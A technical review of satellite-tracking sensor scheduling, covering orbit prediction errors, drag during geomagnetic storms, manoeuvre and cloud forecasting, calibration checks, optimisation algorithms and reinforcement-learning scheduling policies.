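The US military publishes most orbits as two-line elements, a compact format designed for a simplified orbit model called SGP4. The format has no field for a covariance, so users have to measure the errors themselves, usually by propagating an old set of elements forward and comparing the result with a newer set. Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, did this for 501 Starlink satellites in April 2026. Buitrago Montenegro (2026), in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, did it for the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 and the commercial radar satellite ICEYE-X36, which came within a kilometre of each other in October 2026.

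| Satellites | Measure | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Starlinks, 550 km | Median | 2.6 km | 5.6 km | 15.7 km |
| Newer Starlinks (v2-mini), 550 km | Median | 4.5 km | 25.1 km | 101.7 km |
| ICEYE-X36 | 95th percentile | 1.0 km | 5.5 km | 32.1 km |
| Cosmos 2612 | 95th percentile | 0.8 km | 2.9 km | 21.2 km |

If 8.7 km is the limit, half of the newer Starlinks exceed it within about a day and a half, and half of the older ones within about four days. A single expiry time for every low-orbit object would therefore be a poor rule, even within one company's fleet at one altitude. Recent elements usually leave plenty of margin. The median error at six hours across all of Jankovic's satellites was 0.94 km, and much of that may come from the elements used for comparison, which are uncertain by about a kilometre. *Diffuse and specular brightness models applied to LEO satellites*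 (2026) reports that OneWeb satellites appeared in real images within two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) of their predicted positions.

These results are better than a scheduler can expect. Jankovic and Buitrago Montenegro both excluded intervals in which they detected a manoeuvre, but a scheduler planning tomorrow's observations cannot. Jankovic's exclusions removed 19% of the matched pairs.

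A more detailed orbit model doesn't help much on its own either. Jankovic also carried the same elements forward with a high-fidelity NASA program, and SGP4 was closer to the comparison positions in 65 to 75% of cases, depending on the interval. The test favours SGP4 somewhat, since those positions also come from SGP4. Still, improving the starting orbits before adopting a more detailed model is sound practical advice.

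### Drag and space weather

In low orbit, drag causes most of the error that remains. It slows a satellite at a rate of

$$a_{\text{drag}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^{2}\,\frac{C_D A}{m}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the satellite's speed through it, $A$ its frontal area, $m$ its mass and $C_D$ its drag coefficient. Density forecasts are at their worst during a geomagnetic storm, when material from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and heats the upper atmosphere.

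*Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm* (Parker and Linares, 2024) examines the largest geomagnetic storm in over 20 years. The standard index of geomagnetic activity peaked at 400, and official forecasts underpredicted its initial rise by 100 to 300, even one day ahead. Once the storm had mostly passed, the forecasts were far too high. According to an atmosphere model, the density at an altitude of 400 km rose to as much as six times its value 12 hours earlier. The Earth-observation satellite Kanopus-V 3 went from losing 38 metres of altitude a day to losing 180.

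If a schedule assumed the quiet rate of decay, the satellite's orbit would be 142 metres smaller than predicted after a day. At 15 revolutions a day, the satellite would then be about 10 km ahead of its predicted position, outside the half-degree field of view at a range of 1,000 km. After two days at the same rate, it would be 40 km ahead. New orbital elements for Kanopus-V 3 also came less often during the storm, when schedulers needed them more.

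Learned models do help forecast atmospheric density. In *A Machine-learning-Based Global Thermospheric Density Forecasting Model*, Wang and Bai (2026) trained a neural network to forecast density up to six hours ahead from the previous three hours of space weather and the output of two older models, NRLMSISE-00 and JB2008. In a moderately disturbed month, its typical error was 67 to 68% below that of NRLMSISE-00 and 28 to 30% below that of JB2008, even though both older models were given the space weather for the time being predicted. During the May 2024 storm, the network's error was 56 to 69% below that of WAM-IPE, a physics-based forecasting model. It still missed the true density by 22 to 37% on average and did not always predict the peaks correctly.

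If such a forecast had been 30% too low throughout the storm, Kanopus-V 3 would have been about 4 km from its predicted position after a day, instead of 10 km, and still in the telescope's field of view. But the forecast would need refreshing every six hours, so a scheduler that fixes its plan a day ahead would benefit little. Wang and Bai tested density predictions, not satellite positions, and they vouch for the network only at altitudes between about 300 and 520 km.

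*Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026), a review, cites a smaller improvement over a stronger baseline, with one learned model coming 11% closer to satellite measurements than the operational High Accuracy Satellite Drag Model. Even a perfect density forecast would leave some error in the predicted position, because drag also depends on the satellite's drag coefficient, which varies with its shape and attitude.

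Another approach keeps the existing atmosphere model and predicts the orbit errors that result. In *Machine Learning Argument of Latitude Error Model*, Moody, Axelrad and Russell (2026) started from the US military's more precise orbits for large satellites and rocket bodies that do not manoeuvre. The median error after 1 to 1.5 days was 134.5 metres, compared with the kilometres typical of public orbital elements. The team then trained models to predict a single number, the error in how far round its orbit an object has travelled, from inputs including the object's drag properties, solar activity and the prediction errors of the previous two days. For one example satellite, correcting this error using its true value eliminated over 95% of the position error after five days. A real forecast has to estimate that value, so this is the most the correction could achieve for that satellite.

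Moody and colleagues also correct the covariance. If the software ignores errors in the drag model, the covariance it carries forward is usually too small, and the scheduler will overestimate how long it can wait.

### Manoeuvres

A manoeuvre can make an orbit prediction unusable within minutes. On 30 September 2026, Cosmos 2612 raised its orbit by about 47 km. It then fell some 440 km further behind its previously predicted position with each revolution. The prediction error for this satellite usually grew by less than a kilometre a day.

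Many satellites manoeuvre on a routine, which gives a model something to learn. Cipollone and Di Lizia (2025), in *LSTM-based maneuver detection for resident space object catalog maintenance*, trained a neural network designed for sequences to estimate the probability that a satellite will manoeuvre within a set time, and tested it on real data from low orbit. A scheduler can use that probability directly. If the chance of a manoeuvre before the window is $q$, the chance of finding the satellite in the field is

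$$p_{\text{field}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{stay}}+q\,p_{\text{move}}$$

where $p_{\text{stay}}$ and $p_{\text{move}}$ are the chances without and with a manoeuvre. When $q$ is high, it makes sense to observe the satellite soon after the expected manoeuvre, before it has drifted far.

Accuracy figures can mislead buyers of such a model because few satellites manoeuvre at any one time. Parker and Linares found that in the quiet days before the May 2024 storm, about 300 of nearly 10,000 working low-orbit satellites were manoeuvring at a time. A program that always predicted "no manoeuvre" would have been right about 97% of the time. It is more useful to know what share of real manoeuvres the model predicted, and how often it predicted one that didn't happen.

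Routines also change. *Python-based tools for characterizing geosynchronous satellite behavior and evaluating maneuver prediction techniques*, an MIT work, warns that the frequency, size and direction of a satellite's manoeuvres can differ from one station-keeping cycle to the next. The manoeuvres that matter most to a team watching for threats tend to be those that break the pattern. Before its September move, Cosmos 2612 had made no large manoeuvre since mid-May, so a model trained on its summer data would have been unlikely to predict one. During the storm, thousands of satellites manoeuvred within a short time, most of them Starlinks correcting their altitude automatically. A model that treats each satellite separately would have missed the storm as the common cause.

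### Cloud and detection

A clear sky and a correct prediction still do not guarantee a measurement. The chance that a window will yield one is a product:

$$p = p_{\text{clear}}\times p_{\text{field}}\times p_{\text{detect}}$$

Each factor is the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. With values of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.9, their product is about 0.6, so a scheduler that treats this window as a certain observation will be wrong about four times in ten.

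In June 2025 Joint Commercial Operations listed forecasts of cloud, rain and wind at each sensor site among its unmet needs, along with a predicted probability of collection. There seem to be few published measurements of how much learned cloud forecasts improve satellite tracking. A supplier of such a forecast should at least show that it beats two free alternatives, the site's average cloud cover for the month and the assumption that the next hour will be like the current one.

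Cloud also tends to affect neighbouring telescopes at the same time. If two telescopes each have a 70% chance of clear sky and their weather is unrelated, the chance that at least one is clear is 91%. If they stand side by side, the chance is still about 70%. A scheduler that treats the weather as unrelated in both cases will overestimate the second pair's chance by about 21 percentage points.

The simulations by Harris and colleagues show that an object can satisfy the visibility constraints and still go undetected. The tasking program MACHINA scheduled an average of 62 collections per run on the newly launched object, all of which satisfied those constraints. While the object was in low orbit, the telescopes produced no measurements of it, even though it was in their field of view. It moved so fast that a short exposure might leave it too faint to detect, while a long one smeared the reference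 stars the software needs. For these telescopes and this kind of object, $p_{\text{detect}}$ was close to zero.

A simple model would be enough to catch this. Past successes and failures, sorted by sensor and by the object's brightness, speed across the sky and distance from the Moon, would give a usable estimate, and a logistic regression (a simple formula fitted to yes-or-no outcomes) could cover rare combinations. Joint Commercial Operations wanted a similar record of what each sensor actually collects, to help match sensors to objects.

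### What no scheduler can repair

In June 2025, Joint Commercial Operations met 5% of the need for data on high-interest objects in low orbit. It attributed the shortfall mainly to oceans and to land where it could not easily host sensors. Better scheduling would presumably have helped a little, but even doubling the yield would have met only 10% of the need.

Near geostationary orbit, it covered its high-interest objects 50 to 67% of the time because most of its sensors for that region were telescopes that could not work by day. This left a gap of 8 to 12 hours in every 24, which radio receivers partly filled for some satellites.

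The remedy is to use different sensors. Joint Commercial Operations was adding telescopes in orbit, which it expected to close most of the low-orbit gap. These telescopes would still miss objects that were in the Earth's shadow, below 500 km or smaller than a metre, so the organisation wanted radar and other types of sensor for those.

Before buying a scheduler, an operator can calculate the most that any scheduler could achieve by running the window calculation with every sensor free to observe every object and counting how much of the requirement the windows could satisfy. For example, Yuan and Lin's trial planned observations for 12 telescopes at one site. Of 4,164 objects in medium and high orbits, 3,040 were observable and 2,488 were scheduled. About two thirds of the 1,676 unscheduled objects were never observable during the period, so a better scheduler could have added at most the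 other 552.

### Checking the probabilities

A forecast is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check window forecasts, save each stated probability before the observation, group similar values and compare them with the results. Here is an invented example:

| Stated chance | Windows | Successful | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 72 | 48% |
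| 70% | 300 | 204 | 68% |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% |

The first two rows are fine. The 15-point shortfall in the third looks serious, because chance alone would normally move the rate by only a point or two. But two cloudy nights could explain it if those 400 windows fell on only ten nights, so the number of nights matters as well as the number of windows when judging whether the model is at fault.

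A program that gives every window the long-run average of 60% will be well calibrated but useless for choosing between windows. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate good windows from bad ones. It is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Always answering 60% would score 0.24, so a model has to score below that.

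The records need a reason for each failure, since cloud, a missed detection and an object that was not at its catalogued position need different fixes. In June 2025 Joint Commercial Operations had no automatic alert for a failed task. Without reports of failed attempts, analysts can't distinguish a bad forecast from an observation that no one tried to make. The scheduler's own history is also biased, because the scheduler picks the windows that look best and rarely tests the unpromising ones. Scheduling a few of those at random, using perhaps 1% of sensor time, would show whether they are as bad as the model predicts.

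Orbit uncertainty needs its own check. If $\tilde{x}$ is the difference between the estimated and true values and $P$ is the covariance, the Mahalanobis distance

$$d=\sqrt{\tilde{x}^{T}P^{-1}\tilde{x}}$$

gives the error in units of the stated uncertainty. Harris and colleagues expect all estimates to lie within 3, which is too strict. For a full set of six numbers, about 17% will lie beyond 3 even if the covariance is exactly right and the errors follow a bell curve. For position alone, about 3% will. The average of $d^2$ makes a better test: it should be close to 6 for the full set and 3 for position, and a much larger value means that the covariance is too small.

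Errors can also be smaller than stated. Wang and Bai gave each density forecast a range of two standard deviations either side, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In quiet and moderately disturbed periods, it did so more than 99% of the time. They count this as well calibrated, but the ranges were wider than necessary, and a scheduler using them would revisit some objects sooner than it had to. In the storm, the figure was between 95 and 98.5%. An operator should therefore check stormy and quiet periods separately, and one-hour and one-day forecasts separately, because ranges that are too wide in some cases and too narrow in others can look right on average.

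## Building the schedule by optimisation

Once the software has calculated the observation windows and someone has defined the objective, the scheduler must choose which observations to make. Optimisation methods differ mainly in how far ahead they plan and whether they can show how good the resulting schedule is.

### The formal problem

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues divide time into steps and write the choice at each step as a list of numbers, one per sensor. With $N$ objects and $M$ sensors, sensor $j$ at step $k$ gets a number $a_{j,k}$ from 0 to $N$, where 0 means it stays idle and $i$ means it observes object $i$. A feasibility table has an entry $m_{ji,k}$ that is 1 when object $i$ is within reach of sensor $j$ at step $k$, and 0 otherwise. The scheduler may assign sensor $j$ to object $i$ only when this entry is 1. Because the entries can only be 0 or 1, the chance of success should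 be included in the observation's value. An observation worth 10 with a 60% chance of success should count as 6.

Without the table, each sensor has $N+1$ options at every step, so there are up to $(N+1)^M$ joint choices. For 30 objects and 4 sensors, that is $31^4$, or 923,521, for one step and about 853 billion for two. The table removes most of these. If each sensor has only three objects in view, there are $4^4=256$ joint choices per step, but an hour of one-minute steps still allows about $10^{144}$ different schedules. No computer can check them all, so every practical method has to discard most of them without evaluating them.

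### What "NP-hard" means in practice

In *Space Domain Awareness Sensor Scheduling with Optimality Certificates*, Dhingra, DeJac and colleagues call sensor scheduling NP-hard even under restrictive assumptions. (They work for Orbit Logic, which sells a scheduler called Heimdall.) No known method is guaranteed to find the best answer to an NP-hard problem in every case without the computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger.

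NP-hardness describes the worst cases. A given night's problem may be much easier, and software often finds the best schedule for problems with thousands of objects, or one that is provably close to it. Some parts of the problem, such as assigning sensors optimally for a single step, aren't NP-hard. So if a vendor is asked how far its schedules fall short of the best, "it's NP-hard" is not a good answer.

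### Greedy choice and assignment

Suppose two sensors can observe two objects, with these values, and a second observation of the same object adds nothing.

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Sensor 2 | 8 | not visible |

A greedy scheduler takes the highest value in the table, crosses out that sensor and that object, and repeats. Here it sends sensor 1 to A. Sensor 2 can see only A, so it stays idle and the total is 10. The best plan sends sensor 1 to B and sensor 2 to A, for a total of 17.

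Greedy choice needs little more than sorting, so it is fast for a catalogue of any size. For a single step in which values simply add up, it always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Each sensor-object pair it picks can block at most two pairs in the best plan, one with the same sensor and one with the same object, and neither is worth more than the pair it picked. This guarantee no longer holds once slewing matters. Dhingra and colleagues cite a known result for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Always going to the nearest unvisited city can produce the worst possible route.

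In *A Regional Greedy Algorithm for Space Domain Awareness Resource Allocation*, Owens Fahrner proposes a more elaborate greedy method, called "block greedy", for watching the geostationary belt. Its objective rewards the number of targets seen and penalises the use of sensors. The method finds an approximate regional maximum, which can be below the overall best.

An assignment method considers the whole table of sensor-object values before committing any sensor. One version works like an auction. Suppose object A is worth 10 to sensor 1 and 8 to sensor 2, while object B is worth 9 to sensor 1 and nothing to sensor 2. Both sensors bid for A, which raises its price. Once the price passes 1, sensor 1 gains more from B, whose price is still zero. Sensor 2 then gets A, and the total value is 17. Computing time grows roughly with the cube of the table's size, which is manageable for thousands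 of objects.

In *Large constellation tracking*, Ravago, Shah and colleagues scheduled six simulated ground radars to track a constellation of 4,425 satellites. They scored tasks by the information each would provide and divided them among the radars with a ranked assignment algorithm. Ravago and Jones (2021), in *Risk-aware sensor scheduling and tracking of large constellations*, addressed the same problem with attention to collision warnings. According to Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, that work used closed-loop scheduling for 4,545 low-orbit objects, in which observations updated the orbits and the updated orbits informed the next round of scheduling.

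Dividing the work among sensor networks can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Maximizing the Utility of Non-Traditional Sensor Network Data for SDA*, an earlier Orbit Logic paper by Dhingra, DeJac and colleagues, found that coordinating the networks more than doubled the impact of commercial data purchases. Orbit Logic sells coordination software, but a gain of that size is plausible where suppliers would otherwise all work down the same list, as they did at Joint Commercial Operations in 2025.

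Assignment optimises only the current step, which is a serious weakness. Suppose one sensor can see object A (value 10) for the next two steps, but object B (value 9) sets after the first. Assignment schedules A first and misses B, for a total of 10. Observing B first and then A would give 19.

### Integer programming

An integer program covers the whole period at once. It has a yes-or-no variable $x_{jik}$ for every combination of sensor, object and time step, equal to 1 if sensor $j$ observes object $i$ at step $k$. If $v_{jik}$ is the value of that observation, a simple version is

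$$\max \sum_{j,i,k} v_{jik}\,x_{jik}$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x_{jik}\le 1,\qquad x_{jik}\le m_{ji,k},\qquad \sum_{j,k}x_{jik}\ge 2$$

The first limit allows each sensor one object at a time, and the second restricts observations to those the feasibility table allows. The third requires at least two observations of every object. *Multi-Spacecraft Predictive Sensor Tasking for Cislunar Space Situational Awareness* includes that rule because a single measurement of angles is not enough to determine an orbit. The paper also makes each time step long enough for a sensor to complete its exposure and turn to the next target.

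Solvers usually work by branch and bound. The two-sensor example is small enough to follow by hand:

1. Relax a rule to get an optimistic total. If both sensors could earn full value from A, the total would be $10+8=18$, so no real plan can beat 18.
2. Split the problem on one decision. If sensor 2 observes A, sensor 1 has to take B, and the total is 17.
3. If sensor 2 does not observe A, it is idle, and the total cannot exceed 10.
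4. Since 10 is less than 17, discard that whole branch. The plan worth 17 is the best.

In a real problem, the solver calculates its optimistic totals by allowing fractions of an observation, such as 0.4, because computers can solve that easier problem quickly. Discarding one branch may rule out billions of schedules.

A plain sum gives the fifth observation of an object the same value as the first. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations* (Niziolek, Draves and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making the reward piecewise linear, with each segment less steep than the one before. Repeated observations then have diminishing returns, and a linear solver can still handle the problem.

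Hard limits can make the scheduling problem unsolvable. If one object is below the horizon all night, no schedule can observe it twice, so the solver finds no solution and returns no plan. For overloaded networks, Dhingra and colleagues offer a softer version that minimises total violation time, the amount by which gaps overrun their limits. The scheduler always gets a plan, and the operator can see where it exceeds the limits.

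The main difficulty is the size of the problem. With 10,000 objects, 27 sensors and one-minute steps, a 24-hour plan has about 390 million yes-or-no variables. But a ground site can see only about 1.5% of the objects at 500 km altitude at any moment (counting those at least 10° above the horizon), so deleting the impossible combinations would leave about six million. Shtofenmakher and Balakrishnan (2025) take advantage of this in *Vehicle Routing Problem Formulation for Efficient Tracking of Objects*. They treated the sensors like delivery vans and the objects like customers, and solved a problem with 10,000 objects and 27 ground sensors. According to Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, another 2025 paper by the same pair, on scheduling satellite constellations, handles about 20,000 objects with 24 sensors.

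Shimane's *Multi-Sensor Tasking for Ground-Based Space Situational Awareness via Job-Shop Scheduling Problem* gives tractable optimisation programs for scheduling one or several telescopes over a few hours to a few nights. Each telescope has to follow a pass for an exposure time that the user sets.

Some problems are still too large after this trimming. *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* presents a method for choosing together where to put observing satellites near the Moon and when each should observe, send data and recharge. Commercial solvers perform worse as the number of target scenarios grows, so the paper also tries column generation, which starts with a handful of complete schedules for each possible orbit, finds the best combination, and then adds only new schedules that could improve it. On average, planning placement and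 scheduling together did better than two methods that planned them one after the other.

Niziolek and colleagues instead divide the problem among teams of satellites. In their simulated constellation of 108 Earth-observing satellites, command satellites bid for targets, and each works out its bids by solving a small integer program for its own team. No single computer has to solve the whole problem, and the constellation can keep working if it loses a satellite. But nobody can prove that the combined schedule is the best possible, even if each team's schedule is the best for that team.

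### Receding-horizon planning

A 24-hour plan depends on forecasts that will be wrong before the plan ends. Receding-horizon planning reduces the effect of these errors. The scheduler plans a few hours ahead, carries out only the first part, updates the catalogue with the results, and plans again. It can use any of the other methods to make each plan.

A longer horizon can find better plans but takes more computing. In the example where B sets early, the scheduler finds the plan worth 19 with a horizon of two steps but not with a horizon of one. Much of the extra computing, however, is spent on windows that cloud or a manoeuvre will have changed by the time they arrive. A scheduler that replans every ten minutes has to solve 144 problems a day, so each one must be small. For low orbit, a sensible starting point is a horizon long enough to include each important object's next pass, so that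 the scheduler can work out whether an observation can wait until then.

*Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (Perone and Hays, 2026) applies the idea to a group of satellites that track nearby objects without a central scheduler. After each observation, the satellites agree on a short list of next targets. Each target's score accounts for the viewing direction, because observing along the longest axis of an uncertainty ellipsoid does little to reduce the uncertainty along that axis. Satellites may not change targets while turning, because that would waste fuel. In simulations, the method gave a better trade-off between fuel use and uncertainty than existing methods. It plans from the current state of the catalogue without simulating how the uncertainties will grow, which reduces computation but makes longer plans somewhat worse.

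### Tree search

Tree search builds a schedule one observation at a time. The root of the tree is an empty schedule, and each branch adds one possible next observation. Federici, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, in *Optimal Sensor Tasking for Space Domain Awareness via a Beam A*-Search Algorithm*, use a method called A* (pronounced "A star"), which ranks every partial schedule by

$$f = J + h$$

where $J$ is the score so far and $h$ is an optimistic estimate of what the rest of the night could add. For low-orbit objects, $h$ is roughly the largest number of remaining passes that could fit, multiplied by the average score of that many top-scoring objects. The program keeps extending the partial schedule with the highest $f$. When a complete schedule comes to the top of the ranking, it must be the best, because every other schedule scores lower even on an optimistic estimate.

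But the list of partial schedules can grow exponentially, so Beam A* keeps only a fixed number of them. The best setting kept five times as many as there were objects. When the list is full, a new candidate can replace the worst one, with some randomness in the choice. Beam A* can't guarantee the best schedule, because it may discard the start of that schedule. Longer lists don't always help, because with a cap on computing, very long ones left the program without a complete schedule when it had to stop.

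Federici and colleagues tested the method using the characteristics of one real telescope and one 8.5-hour night in Arizona, with 90 low-orbit satellites, 33 geostationary satellites and random scores between 1 and 3. When they scheduled both groups together, the telescope could observe all 33 geostationary satellites and 20 of the low-orbit ones, because the geostationary observations fitted into the waits between low-orbit passes. They compared the best of 50 runs of their method with exact A*, so an operator who runs the program once may get a worse schedule.

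### How large a problem each method can handle

| Work | Problem | Computing time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shtofenmakher and Balakrishnan | 100 objects, 4 sensors, 5 hours | Under 5 minutes, laptop | Global or regional optimum |
| Shtofenmakher and Balakrishnan | 10,000 objects, 27 sensors, 24 hours | About 4 hours, computing cluster | Global or regional optimum |
| Federici and colleagues | 33 geostationary objects, 1 telescope | 23 seconds (exact A*: 16 minutes) | Observing time within 0.08% of best |
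| Federici and colleagues | 90 low-orbit objects, 1 telescope | Under 30 seconds (exact A*: 5 minutes) | Score within 3.5% of best |
| Dhingra and colleagues | 90 objects, 4 hours | 22 seconds | No bound available |
| Dhingra and colleagues | 10,000 objects, 30 sensors, 24 hours | Under 2 minutes | No bound reported |

The two largest problems are close in size, but one took about 120 times as long as the other. This ratio is only a rough indication of how much longer it takes to look for an optimum, because the machines and the exact problems differ. Four hours is acceptable for a daily plan but far too slow after an unexpected manoeuvre.

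A local optimum is the best schedule among similar ones, but a less similar schedule may be better. Buyers should therefore ask whether a supplier's "optimal" schedule is a local optimum or the best of all possible schedules.

### What a guarantee of optimality covers

A proof of optimality shows that no other schedule scores higher under the values, windows, slew times and time steps in the model. If the catalogue lists the wrong position for an object, the optimal plan will still point a telescope at that position.

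In the two-sensor example, if cloud covers sensor 2, the "optimal" plan yields only the 9 from B, one less than the greedy plan. If sensor 1 is certain to succeed and the chance of clear sky at sensor 2 is $p$, the plan's expected total is $9+8p$, which still beats the greedy plan's 10 whenever $p$ is above one in eight. But a scheduler that ignores cloud will choose the same plan, with the same proof of optimality, even when $p$ is one in twenty.

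Searching for the exact optimum is rarely worth much computing time. If the success probabilities are uncertain by ten percentage points, a schedule within 2% of the optimum is just as good in practice, and the effort would be better put into improving the forecasts.

### Why these methods are easy to audit

The limits are explicit, so a short separate program can check any schedule against them. It confirms that each sensor observes only one object at a time, that every observation falls inside a window, and that the sensor has time to slew between observations. The checker does not depend on how the scheduler works, so the operator can keep using it after changing to a different scheduling method.

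Optimisation can also supply a bound, which limits how much better any other schedule could be. When the goal is a high score, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{bound}-\text{score}}{\text{bound}}$$

In the two-sensor example, the greedy plan has a gap of 44% and the best plan has a gap of 6%, both measured against the quick bound of 18. The best plan has no true shortfall, so its gap comes entirely from the loose bound. A gap is therefore only an upper limit on the shortfall, and a large one can come from a loose bound or a bad schedule.

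Many schedulers provide no bound on how much better the best possible schedule could be. Valicka, Garcia and colleagues criticise the rule-based tools common in satellite scheduling for this in *Mixed-integer programming models for optimal constellation scheduling given cloud cover uncertainty*. Chowdhury and colleagues used two standard optimisers to point 100 simulated sensors and got expected totals of 89.3 and 86.5 objects, with quite different pointing directions. Neither result shows whether a higher total, such as 95, was possible.

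Dhingra and colleagues tested Heimdall on a small problem, with 10 objects over 24 hours. The goal was to meet every revisit requirement with as little slewing and observing time as possible, so they calculated a lower bound on that time. The calculation required an observation in each group of time blocks but ignored the exact timing within a block. Heimdall's schedule came within 17.6% of the bound, which took thousands of times longer to calculate than the schedule. They could not calculate the bound for 90 objects, so the test cannot prove that Heimdall would do as well with thousands, and buyers must judge whether it would. This is still better evidence than most buyers get. The test also helped the company improve the algorithm, whose earlier schedules were further from the bound.

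The other advantage is that the same inputs should give the same schedule, so an investigator can find out months later why nobody observed an object. This is not automatic. Random choices, as in Beam A*, can make the schedule differ between runs unless the software records the random seed. Time limits can too, because a faster computer searches further before it has to stop. The log should therefore include the inputs, software version, settings, seed, and the best schedule and bound when the search ended.

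### When a simple rule is good enough

For one sensor with one free slot, picking the highest-value observation is optimal. Greedy selection also gives the same result as solving the assignment problem when no two sensors can see the same object. The potential gain from coordinating sensors grows as their views overlap more.

The benefit of optimisation also depends on how busy the sensors are. In their 90-object test, Dhingra and colleagues compared Heimdall with three quick rules. One weighed slew time against the time left before each revisit limit, one planned a short route through the next few objects, and one always took the object with the earliest deadline. Some of the rules met every requirement at the original observation length. When the team doubled or tripled that length, leaving the sensors little time to spare, the rules began to miss deadlines that Heimdall still met. At double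 length, the earliest-deadline rule broke more limits than the slew-time rule, but only by small amounts. Whether many short overruns are better than a few long ones depends on the mission.

Heimdall's results show how quickly the returns from optimisation can diminish. Its first pass took 0.38 seconds and met every requirement with 1,274 observations. Further optimisation cut the number of observations by about 6% but brought the total time to about 22 seconds. That reduction is worthwhile if wear on an expensive radar is a concern, but probably not if the sensor is a telescope that would otherwise be idle.

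Operators can also predict what a simple rule will do. In the scheduler that Yuan and Lin describe, an object's weight drops to zero after a successful observation and then recovers with time, faster for objects that an operator has marked as important. Anyone on shift can work out why an object is near the top of the list. An organisation that buys an optimiser should keep a rule like this installed, to measure how much the optimiser improves on it and to produce a schedule if the solver fails to finish.

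## Training a policy to choose observations

An optimiser can't start searching until the night's scheduling problem is defined. With a trained policy, most of the computing happens beforehand in a simulator, and the policy can then choose an observation in a few milliseconds.

### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The state is what the scheduler knows at a given moment, such as each object's estimated orbit and covariance, and where each sensor is pointing. An action points a sensor at an object or leaves the sensor where it is. A simulator then moves every object along its orbit, computes what the sensor observed, updates the covariances and calculates a reward.

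Training aims for the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose again that a sensor can see object A (value 10) for two steps, but object B (value 9) sets after the first step. Taking A first earns 10, while taking B first earns $9+10\gamma$. With any $\gamma$ above 0.1, a successful policy learns to take B first without being programmed to look ahead.

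Many of these policies learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works roughly like this:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its choices are close to random.
2. It runs through many simulated episodes, drawing each action at random from the probabilities it has calculated. It therefore sometimes tries actions that it rates as poor.
3. A second output, called the critic, estimates the total reward to expect from each state. The advantage $A$ of an action is the amount by which the result beat that estimate.
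4. The training program adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
5. After millions of choices, engineers freeze the weights and put the policy to use.

In step 4, the program maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes any benefit from moving $\rho$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1, so one lucky batch of episodes cannot change the policy much.

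A policy's goal is built in during training, so changing it means retraining the policy, unless the developers made the priorities one of its inputs. An optimiser is easier to change because a new weight takes effect on its next run.

### Early policies

The first policies for this task, in 2016 and 2017, tracked up to 300 objects near geostationary orbit and assumed that sensors could always see all of them. In *Optimal Tasking of Ground-Based Sensors for Space Situational Awareness*, Siew and Linares (2022) trained a policy for a single telescope under more realistic conditions. They divided the sky into 1,710 patches, each the size of the telescope's field of view, and the policy chose which patch to observe next. Each move and exposure took 9 to 209 seconds. Over 90 simulated minutes, the policy observed more objects and achieved lower average uncertainty than two rules that looked only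 one step ahead.

A fixed grid can hold a catalogue of any size, but when several objects shared a patch, the policy received data only on the most uncertain one. The simulated telescope also had laser ranging, and the software always matched each measurement to the right object. In *Space-Based Sensor Tasking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Siew, Jang and colleagues (2022) trained a similar policy for a sensor in low orbit and compared it with a greedy scheduler.

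*Double Deep Q Networks for Sensor Management in Space Situational Awareness* (Oakes, Richards and colleagues, 2022) compared its telescope policy only with random pointing, an undemanding baseline. A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications to Space Situational Awareness Scenarios* (Oakes, Ralph and Barr), compares long-term policies with greedy ones. With 25 satellites, the best long-term policy left 43% less total uncertainty than its greedy version, but with five satellites the greedy version was slightly better. The rewards during training barely differed, so the benefit of looking ahead may be limited. However, each greedy policy was a wrapper around the trained agent, so the comparison did not test the long-term policies against an independent rule.

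### Copying an optimiser

A network that starts with random weights spends much of its training on bad schedules. Dhingra, DeJac and McGuire avoided some of this in *Machine Learning for Space Domain Awareness Sensor Scheduling* (2024) by first training a network to copy an optimiser. They generated random problems in which a sensor had to observe every object once before a deadline, and solved them with Google's OR-Tools. The network learned to predict the first object in each solution from the slew times and deadlines. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on the harder problem of repeated observations, with penalties for slewing and larger ones for missed deadlines.

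Copying alone produced a better scheduler than 5,000 episodes of reinforcement learning from scratch. After 20,000 episodes of further training, the network's schedules were within 5% of the optimum, with no missed deadlines. As with Heimdall's bound, the optimum is known only for small problems, so the 5% figure may not hold for a full catalogue. The network also has a fixed number of inputs and outputs per object, so a larger catalogue needs a new network.

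### How VISTA chooses

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, some of whom work for the Spanish company Indra, designed VISTA so that the size of its neural network does not depend on the size of the catalogue. In some older designs, the same input might describe one satellite now and a different one a minute later, so the network had to learn the changing meaning of its inputs as well as the task.

VISTA starts with a shortlist. For each sensor, the software discards objects that the sensor cannot observe and ranks the rest by

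$$p=U+0.5\,\tau$$

where $U$ is the object's uncertainty and $\tau$ the time since its last observation, both on scales set by the developers. The top 30 objects go forward in the single-sensor test and the top 60 in the larger ones. The full formula also has terms for observation quality, mission priority, slewing and duplication, but their weights were zero in every reported experiment. Priority does not appear among the network's listed inputs or in its reward either, so the tested policy had no way to favour a satellite under threat over a piece of debris.

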